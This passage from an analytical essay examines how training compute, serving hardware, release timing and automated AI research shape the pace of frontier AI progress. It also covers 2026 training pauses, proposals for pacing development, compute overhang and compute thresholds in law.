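| 2023 | 2.1e25 | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 2e26 | 4.2 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
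| 2025 | 6e26 | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3e27 | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion |

On these figures, the limit was tightest in 2024, when developers could train models about three times larger than they could comfortably serve. GPT-4.5 had a similar problem because OpenAI released it in February 2025, before enough GB200 racks were available. At the size Nesov suggests, it would have needed a chain of five smaller servers and produced at most 44 tokens per second. This is consistent with the model's price, which Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* puts at 15 times GPT-4o's per input token and 10 times per output token.

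The limit is soft. DeepSeek runs V3 across many servers by sending tokens between them, though Nesov doubts this works well for the largest models. A developer can also charge more, accept a slower model, or keep the large model private and distil it into a smaller one. The sizes and compute figures are Nesov's estimates, and no leading company has confirmed them.

Nesov's predictions about timing have a mixed record. In late 2025, he expected OpenAI to keep a model of about GPT-5's size as its flagship until mid or late 2026, because it lacked the hardware to serve a larger one to everyone. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 at twice the price of GPT-5.4. If the price reflects a larger model, as he now believes, OpenAI moved somewhat earlier than he expected. He also thought xAI might offer a 6-trillion-parameter model in early 2026, but in April Elon Musk said xAI was still training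 it.

In April, Nesov predicted that the price of Mythos would fall from $25 to about $10 per million input tokens by the end of the year, once Anthropic had more suitable hardware. Mythos 5 already cost $10 in June, before most of that hardware was due, so the preview's high price may have had other causes. Serving hardware seems to affect which models are practical, but it has not been enough to predict release dates or prices to within a few months.

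Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company holding back a finished model. Anthropic said it did so because of the model's large increase in capabilities, not its size, and limited access to selected partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Fortune reported in May that the company was also having trouble meeting demand for its existing models at peak hours. A chip shortage may have made a wide release harder, but there is no direct evidence that it caused the delay.

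### How shared base models distort the accounts

When several releases share one base model, most of the improvement can seem to need no additional compute. Suppose a developer's old model took 2e26 FLOP to train and scores 140 on the ECI. The developer pretrains a new base model with five times as much compute, releases it, and then releases four updates that differ only in post-training.

| Release | Total training compute (FLOP) | Score | Gain over previous release |
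|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.00e26 | 140 | |
| New base model, first release | 1.00e27 | 145 | 5 |
| First update | 1.02e27 | 148 | 3 |
| Second update | 1.04e27 | 151 | 3 |
| Third update | 1.06e27 | 154 | 3 |
| Fourth update | 1.08e27 | 157 | 3 |

The four updates add 12 of the 17 points and raise training compute by only 8%. An outsider who compares each release with the one before would credit about 70% of the improvement to better data and algorithms.

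The outsider is right if the same updates would also have raised the old model's score by 12 points. But suppose they would have raised it by only 6, because a weaker model succeeds at too few of the RL tasks to learn much from them. Then the larger base model adds 5 points by itself, the updates add 6 by themselves, and the remaining 6 points require both. Shapley values, the averaging method described earlier, give 8 points to the larger base model and 9 to the updates. Compute's share rises from about 30% to 47%, although the released models are the same in both cases.

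The release schedule alone can reverse the error. If the developer had released only the old model and the fourth update, outsiders would have seen a single 17-point improvement alongside a 5.4-fold increase in compute. They could easily have credited the whole improvement to scale, even though much of it came from post-training.

Treating each release as a separate model also distorts statistical studies. If five releases share a base model, a regression includes five scores at nearly the same training compute, with later releases scoring higher. This makes progress appear to depend on time rather than compute. Grouping releases by base model would help, but outsiders would have to partly guess the groups for OpenAI and Anthropic.

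These accounts also usually leave out the compute used for unreleased models that generate synthetic training data for released ones.

### The delay between training and release

Outsiders usually date a model by its release, but its training may have ended much earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. If frontier training compute grows 5-fold a year, it grows 2.6-fold in seven months. GPT-4 was therefore a larger step for its time than it appears when dated by its release.

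The delay can be much shorter now. In late March 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI had finished pretraining Spud, and the company released it as GPT-5.5 on 23 April. A commenter on *GPT-5.5 Released* thought a one-month delay would have required an unprecedented rush in post-training and testing. Nesov had wrongly doubted that GPT-5.5 was Spud for the same reason. Pretraining may have ended well before the report.

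Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and released its first Mythos-class model to the public on 9 June, as reported in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). That 15-week gap does not include training time, and Anthropic may have continued to improve the model during those weeks.

A constant delay between the end of pretraining and release would shift every model's date equally and leave the measured rate of progress unchanged, but a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is. GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 were released 37 months apart, but their pretraining ended about 43 months apart if the reports about Spud are accurate. Using release dates therefore overstates the pace by about 16%, which is far too little to explain the near doubling in the growth of ECI scores since 2024. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's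 spending on training in 2024, it made a simple correction for the delay by counting models released up to three months after the end of the year.

### Progress that appears in jumps

Slow releases can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a company steadily improves its best internal model by 15 ECI points a year. With monthly releases, each new model would be only about 1.25 points better than the last, which is less than the uncertainty of around 3 points in a single score. With yearly releases, the public would see no change for a year and then a jump of 15 points.

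The public's view of what the company can do would also be more out of date. If a model comes out three months after it is finished, and the next release follows a year later, the best public model is on average nine months behind the best internal one. At 15 points a year, the gap is about 11 points. With monthly releases and a one-month delay, the average gap is about 2 points.

Mythos Preview shows how much a single jump can affect a measured trend. In the Anthropic figures cited earlier, the estimated speed-up more than doubles if the change is assumed to begin with Mythos Preview instead of Opus 4.5. A more reliable estimate would use several generations of base models and date each by the end of its training. Developers rarely publish those dates, so outsiders usually must wait for later releases to find out whether a jump started a faster trend.

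## What this means for the pace of frontier AI development

Growth in training compute may slow because money and chips run short, or because developers and governments decide to slow it. AI systems may also take over AI research, which could speed up progress without more chips. The competing views of what drives progress imply a different pace in each case.

### If compute growth slows by itself

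Larger computing projects take longer to complete, and Epoch AI expects this to slow the growth of compute. Investors could in theory pay for a thousandfold increase at once, but nobody knows what it would earn. Epoch AI thinks they are more likely to pay for about ten times as much, see how the resulting models sell, and then decide on the next step. How long they wait depends on the lead time, which is the time from planning a new model to deploying it. Lead times increase with the size of the investment:

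| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

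Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time of the analysis, and this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because companies can shorten some of the delays. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Companies can also apply for permits before they have funding, and better forecasts of the returns would let investors commit sooner. Epoch AI thinks the true effect could plausibly be only half its estimate, which it gives as a year in one place and eight months in another.

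The argument concerns a company's total stock of chips. Training runs can grow faster than the stock for a while by using a larger share of it, and Epoch AI thought this could sustain fivefold yearly growth for another one to two years. That growth can't last. According to Epoch AI's November dashboard, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. If the largest runs grow 5-fold a year, their share of all AI compute has to double every year.

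Nesov reaches a similar conclusion by looking at costs in *Slowdown After 2028*. He estimates that GPT-4 used about 2e25 FLOP in 2022 and that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, would allow a training run of 4e27 FLOP in 2026. That is a 200-fold increase in four years, or 14-fold every two years. Much of the increase comes from higher spending. A training system with 100,000 H100s cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and he expected the Abilene system to cost $22–28 billion. If costs keep rising at this rate, the largest system will cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then.

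Once spending stops rising, compute can grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar improves. Epoch AI's latest estimate of that rate is 1.49-fold a year, or 2.2-fold every two years. On a logarithmic scale, this is 3.3 times slower than 14-fold growth over the same period. With Nesov's own yearly rates, growth is 3.7 times slower. He expects compute to grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, after which repeating that increase would take 22 years.

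Spending in 2026 seems to have kept up with Nesov's projection. Companies rarely publish what a single site costs, but the cost can be estimated roughly from the site's computing power. Nesov's price for a Blackwell chip, including its share of the building and network, works out to $22,000 for the computing power of one H100. At that price, the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, would cost about $33 billion, somewhat more than he expected for the Abilene system.

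His $140 billion system would equal about 15 million H100s. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, about a quarter of that. But according to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest site would pass 15 million H100 equivalents in late 2028.

Forecasts of a slowdown have been wrong before. In the early 2020s, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the growth of training compute could not continue for long and might already be slowing. The largest training run has since reached more than a thousand times the compute of GPT-3. A commenter on Nesov's essay expects a milder slowdown than Nesov does, with compute growing about 1.56-fold a year, because chip factories would continue to expand.

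Pretraining could run short of text before compute growth slows. Mixture-of-experts models need more text for their compute than older designs, and Nesov estimates that a run of 4e27 FLOP might ideally use 400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets developers had disclosed contained 36 to 40 trillion. Repeating a dataset about five times works nearly as well as having five times as much text, so the largest of these would be equivalent to up to 200 trillion tokens. A run of 5e28 FLOP, the size he expects for 2028, would need 1,400 trillion.

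The size of the slowdown would depend on what happens to efficiency gains. The table compares the growth of effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, before and after a hypothetical fall in compute growth from 5-fold to 1.4-fold a year.

| Assumption about efficiency gains | Pace after the slowdown, compared with before |
|---|---|
| They stay at 10-fold a year | 67% |
| They stay at 3-fold a year | 53% |
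| They slow in proportion to compute | 21% |

People who credit better data and algorithms for recent progress would expect a result near the top of this range. The 21% figure follows from the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which efficiency gains come from experiments that also need compute. If RL and longer reasoning explain recent progress, a company could reduce the slowdown by moving chips to those uses, but only until they took up most of its compute.

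Any effect would also take time to appear. Another commenter on Nesov's essay predicted that if compute growth fell sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Companies need time to learn how to use very large training runs, and they would not immediately run out of things to discover with the compute they have.

Slow training would help more than it does now if growth in compute fell to 1.4-fold a year. Tripling the length of a run now provides as much extra compute as about eight months of growth, but at the slower rate it would provide as much as more than three years of growth. Using fewer chips for longer would also reduce the power a run needs, which Epoch AI expects to reach 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs of 2030.

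### If AI systems automate AI research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop that could begin once AI systems can do all of AI research. They would find better algorithms, and the better AI systems built with those algorithms would find further improvements. If progress accelerated this way with a constant amount of hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

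One objection to expecting rapid acceleration is that each new generation of models has to be trained from scratch, which takes months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, examines this with a standard growth model in which each improvement is harder to find than the last. Its median estimate is that, once research is automated, the efficiency of AI software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, but the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

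The need to train each new model raises the estimated number of efficiency doublings required to double the pace of AI progress from five to six. Suppose research for a new generation takes 12 months and the training run another 3, for a total of 15 months. Five doublings of efficiency make research twice as fast, but the generation still takes 9 months because the run still takes 3. The developer can use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute. On the same chips, the run then takes 1.5 months and the whole generation 7.5, half the original time. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20% longer.

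Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if developers can't spread training across enough chips, which may be the case for reinforcement learning on long tasks.

The note also simulates an explosion that begins before developers have shortened their training runs. In this simulation, a run of 1e29 FLOP has just produced the first fully automated AI researcher, and software efficiency initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. Half the compute then goes to research and half to continuous retraining. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the model, though real progress would reach some other limit first.

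| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | Not reported | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run took 100 days, and about twice as long if it took 30. The delay is much larger than 20% because research is already very fast when the simulation begins, while training is still slow. If automation arrives gradually, developers will have time to shorten their training runs. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the note gives the growth in effective training compute after 200 days as 100-fold in one place and 13-fold in its table.

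Slow training therefore matters when AI systems do the research, unlike when people do it and need a new model only once a year. Each generation of these systems has to wait for the previous one to finish its work and for training to end. A developer could train at most four generations a year in sequence with 90-day runs, and barely more than one with 270-day runs. The chips that a slow run leaves free could still be used for experiments, but the AI systems directing those experiments would not improve until the run ended.

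If software efficiency doubles every month and a training run's recipe is fixed at the start, the formula for the best run length gives about six weeks. A 90-day run would achieve about 70% of the maximum effective compute possible by the same date, and a 270-day run would achieve less than 4%.

Forethought points out that better post-training and cheaper inference could speed up the feedback loop of AI improving AI without requiring a new base model. People who think reinforcement learning drove recent progress would give this more weight, and so would expect long pretraining runs to slow an intelligence explosion less.

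There are other possible limits. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls a shortage of compute the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but doubts that it would limit progress until the late stages. Someone who thinks most efficiency gains depend on scale or on large experiments would expect it to limit progress much earlier. Epoch AI adds that research may be hard to divide among very many AI workers, who would achieve little if nobody could coordinate their work and combine the results.

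Extrapolations of release dates don't account for these limits. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, fitted a straight line to model release dates, which predicted roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027. He doubted that daily releases would make sense. They could only be updates to existing base models, unless a developer had many pretraining runs in progress at once.

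### Proposals to pace the frontier

The prospect of automated research led 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies to sign an open letter in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing such research, but did not call for an immediate pause.

In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the United States:

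- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of compute for other purposes, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes. Only 5% would remain for everything else.
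- A rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- A maximum level of risk, judged by independent assessors. Lifland and colleagues think this would be best if done well, but it would need the most preparation.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) developed the idea of compute shares further. Companies would record what all their chips are doing, publish the totals and let an auditor check them. They would then limit research that makes models more capable to a set share of compute. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company spends 64% of its compute on such research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they consider too little time to solve the safety problems.

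IFP, a US think tank, would make the limits conditional. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and companies would have an incentive to move resources elsewhere only after they crossed a threshold. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* also favors adjustable limits on research compute over a pause, arguing that pauses don't give society the most time at the capability levels where society most needs it.

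### The pauses of 2026

Two companies have already interrupted or delayed training for safety reasons.

| Company | What stopped | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | On hold by 18 August, restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | Delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January |

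The August dates come from OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says the company used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. The September pause came after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. Training resumed 11 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the third delay in an essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said the delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve security and alignment and did not follow any incident.

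None of these pauses can show how slower training affects capability. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier advances about 0.4 points in 11 days and 1.6 points in six weeks. Both gains are smaller than the uncertainty of around 3 points in a single score, so the effect might not be visible in the index even if all progress had stopped. Progress probably continued, because the companies paused only certain kinds of work. Nobody knows what they would have released without the pauses, and any effect on a large run would show up only months later.

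Delaying the start of a run may also set progress back by less than the full delay. Over six weeks, efficiency improves by about 14% if it triples each year, or 30% if it grows tenfold, and Anthropic can use those improvements when it starts in January.

Outsiders also have little way to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. But the company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its IPO prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

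Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers. Companies have reason to want a common rule because, as Rodriguez says, a company that holds back alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals.

### Limits that slow training would evade

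These proposals restrict different things, and some would have little effect on a developer that is willing to train slowly.

| What the rule limits | Would slow training evade it? |
|---|---|
| Total training compute per model | No. A slow run performs the same number of operations. |
| Chips or power used at once | Largely. 33,000 H100s in 270 days can match 100,000 in 90. |
| Run length | No. A developer would need more chips to evade this limit. |
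| Share of compute spent on improving models | Partly. The developer can stretch out a large run but has less compute for experiments. |
| Use of new models in AI research | No. A longer run only adds to the wait. |
| Release date | No. This limit doesn't restrict training, so there is nothing for slow training to evade. |

A developer capped at 15% of its compute could still do a large training run. For OpenAI, 15% of estimated capacity at the end of 2025 would be the equivalent of 255,000 H100s. Over 270 days at 40% utilisation, these could perform 2.4e27 operations, almost as many as half of the company's chips could perform in 90 days. But the developer would have to stop nearly all its experiments during the run, so the cap would slow the search for better methods more than it would limit the size of the final model.

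A fixed limit on total training compute can't be stretched in this way, but it becomes weaker as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples every year, a given number of operations will produce as much capability after two years as nine times that number would have at the start. If it improves tenfold every year, the factor would be 100. The limit would weaken much less if most efficiency gains depend on training runs getting larger.

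A limit on releases doesn't stop a company from improving its internal models, so it does little to prevent an intelligence explosion inside the company. It may still affect competitors. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from and might fall about six months further behind. The article predicts that limits on American companies' compute would reduce their lead but probably not eliminate it.

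### Compute overhang

A common objection to limiting training is that it would only postpone progress. While a limit held, the supply of chips would keep growing. When the limit ended, developers could use them all at once, and progress would be faster than if nobody had intervened. If the largest run stayed the same size for two years while available compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a developer could then increase its training compute about sixfold by using the same share of the supply as before.

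AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* calls this unused potential an overhang, and argues that it leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold. First, the limit must end suddenly, or developers must find a way around it. Second, developers must be able to catch up to where they would have been, instead of resuming at the old pace from where they stopped.

A limit on training compute that rises gradually, or is replaced by safety tests for large runs, would cause a smaller jump in AI progress than one that expires on a fixed date. Courts or a later government could still remove the limit suddenly, especially if another country seemed to be taking the lead. A lasting limit that nobody can evade does not cause a jump, however many chips accumulate.

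A full catch-up is doubtful because developers learn from each large run how to do the next one. A run of 1e28 FLOP should go better if the same team completed one of 1e27 the year before. Better models also bring in revenue, investment, talented staff and useful data, and help with research. A developer that had trained nothing larger for two years would have missed much of this. AI Impacts thinks such a developer would partly catch up, but doesn't know how much.

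The current boom provides a loose comparison. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that large chip factories, vast amounts of digital text and computerised workplaces already existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. That growth still took years and a great deal of construction, even though no law had held it back. Existing chips could be moved to training much more quickly.

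The more AI progress depends on compute rather than on data and algorithms, the more capability a limit on compute would hold back, and the more lifting the limit would release. Progress from data and algorithms would continue under the limit. A developer that trains slowly because it has few chips creates no overhang of its own, but one that owns 100,000 chips and trains on a third of them could move the rest to training at short notice.

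Even with some overhang, a delay could be useful if researchers and governments used the time well. AI Impacts worries mainly that progress after the delay might rush through the most dangerous capability levels, where time for safety work is most valuable. Pausing only deployment would have a different effect from pausing training, because companies would keep learning how to build stronger models while society had less chance to adapt to them.

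### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, as did President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. This was reasonable when pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute and models with more pretraining were reliably better. In a joint essay, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter explain why this measure has become less reliable.

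RL can greatly improve a model with little additional compute. OpenAI probably turned GPT-4o into o1 with less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, yet the score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77%. Part of this improvement comes from longer answers, which don't add to training compute. Tools such as web search and programming environments can also make a model far more useful after training has ended.

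Other methods shift compute to places where the law may not count it. When a smaller model is distilled from a larger one, a regulator that looks only at the smaller model's training run misses the compute used to train the larger one. If the threshold were 1e26 FLOP, a smaller model trained with 5e25 would fall below it even if the larger model had taken ten times as much. The usual totals also leave out the compute used by reward models, which score a model's attempts during RL.

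Synthetic data also makes training compute harder to count. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model. The AI Act counts this compute, but the executive order did not. Counting is even harder when models also filter the data or design tasks for training other models.

If better pretraining algorithms were the only change, governments could lower the threshold from time to time. With a threefold yearly efficiency gain, a threshold of 1e26 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3e25 after a year to cover the same capability. The lower threshold would cover more developers and smaller training runs, which are harder to monitor. It also wouldn't solve the problem that some compute isn't counted at all.

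Compute thresholds still have practical advantages. A developer decides roughly how much compute to use before training begins, so a regulator can act before the model exists. Auditors can check the amount afterwards and compare it between companies, which is much harder with data quality or algorithms. A threshold on total compute also covers slow runs, which a threshold on the number of chips would miss.

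The strongest models will probably keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute. A compute threshold can therefore help regulators identify which models to examine, although they can learn little from it about what each model can do. Epoch AI and its co-authors recommend combining the threshold with capability tests, and suggest that governments could also regulate whole companies or particular uses of AI. If rules applied to a whole company, regulators wouldn't have to decide which training run the compute belongs to.
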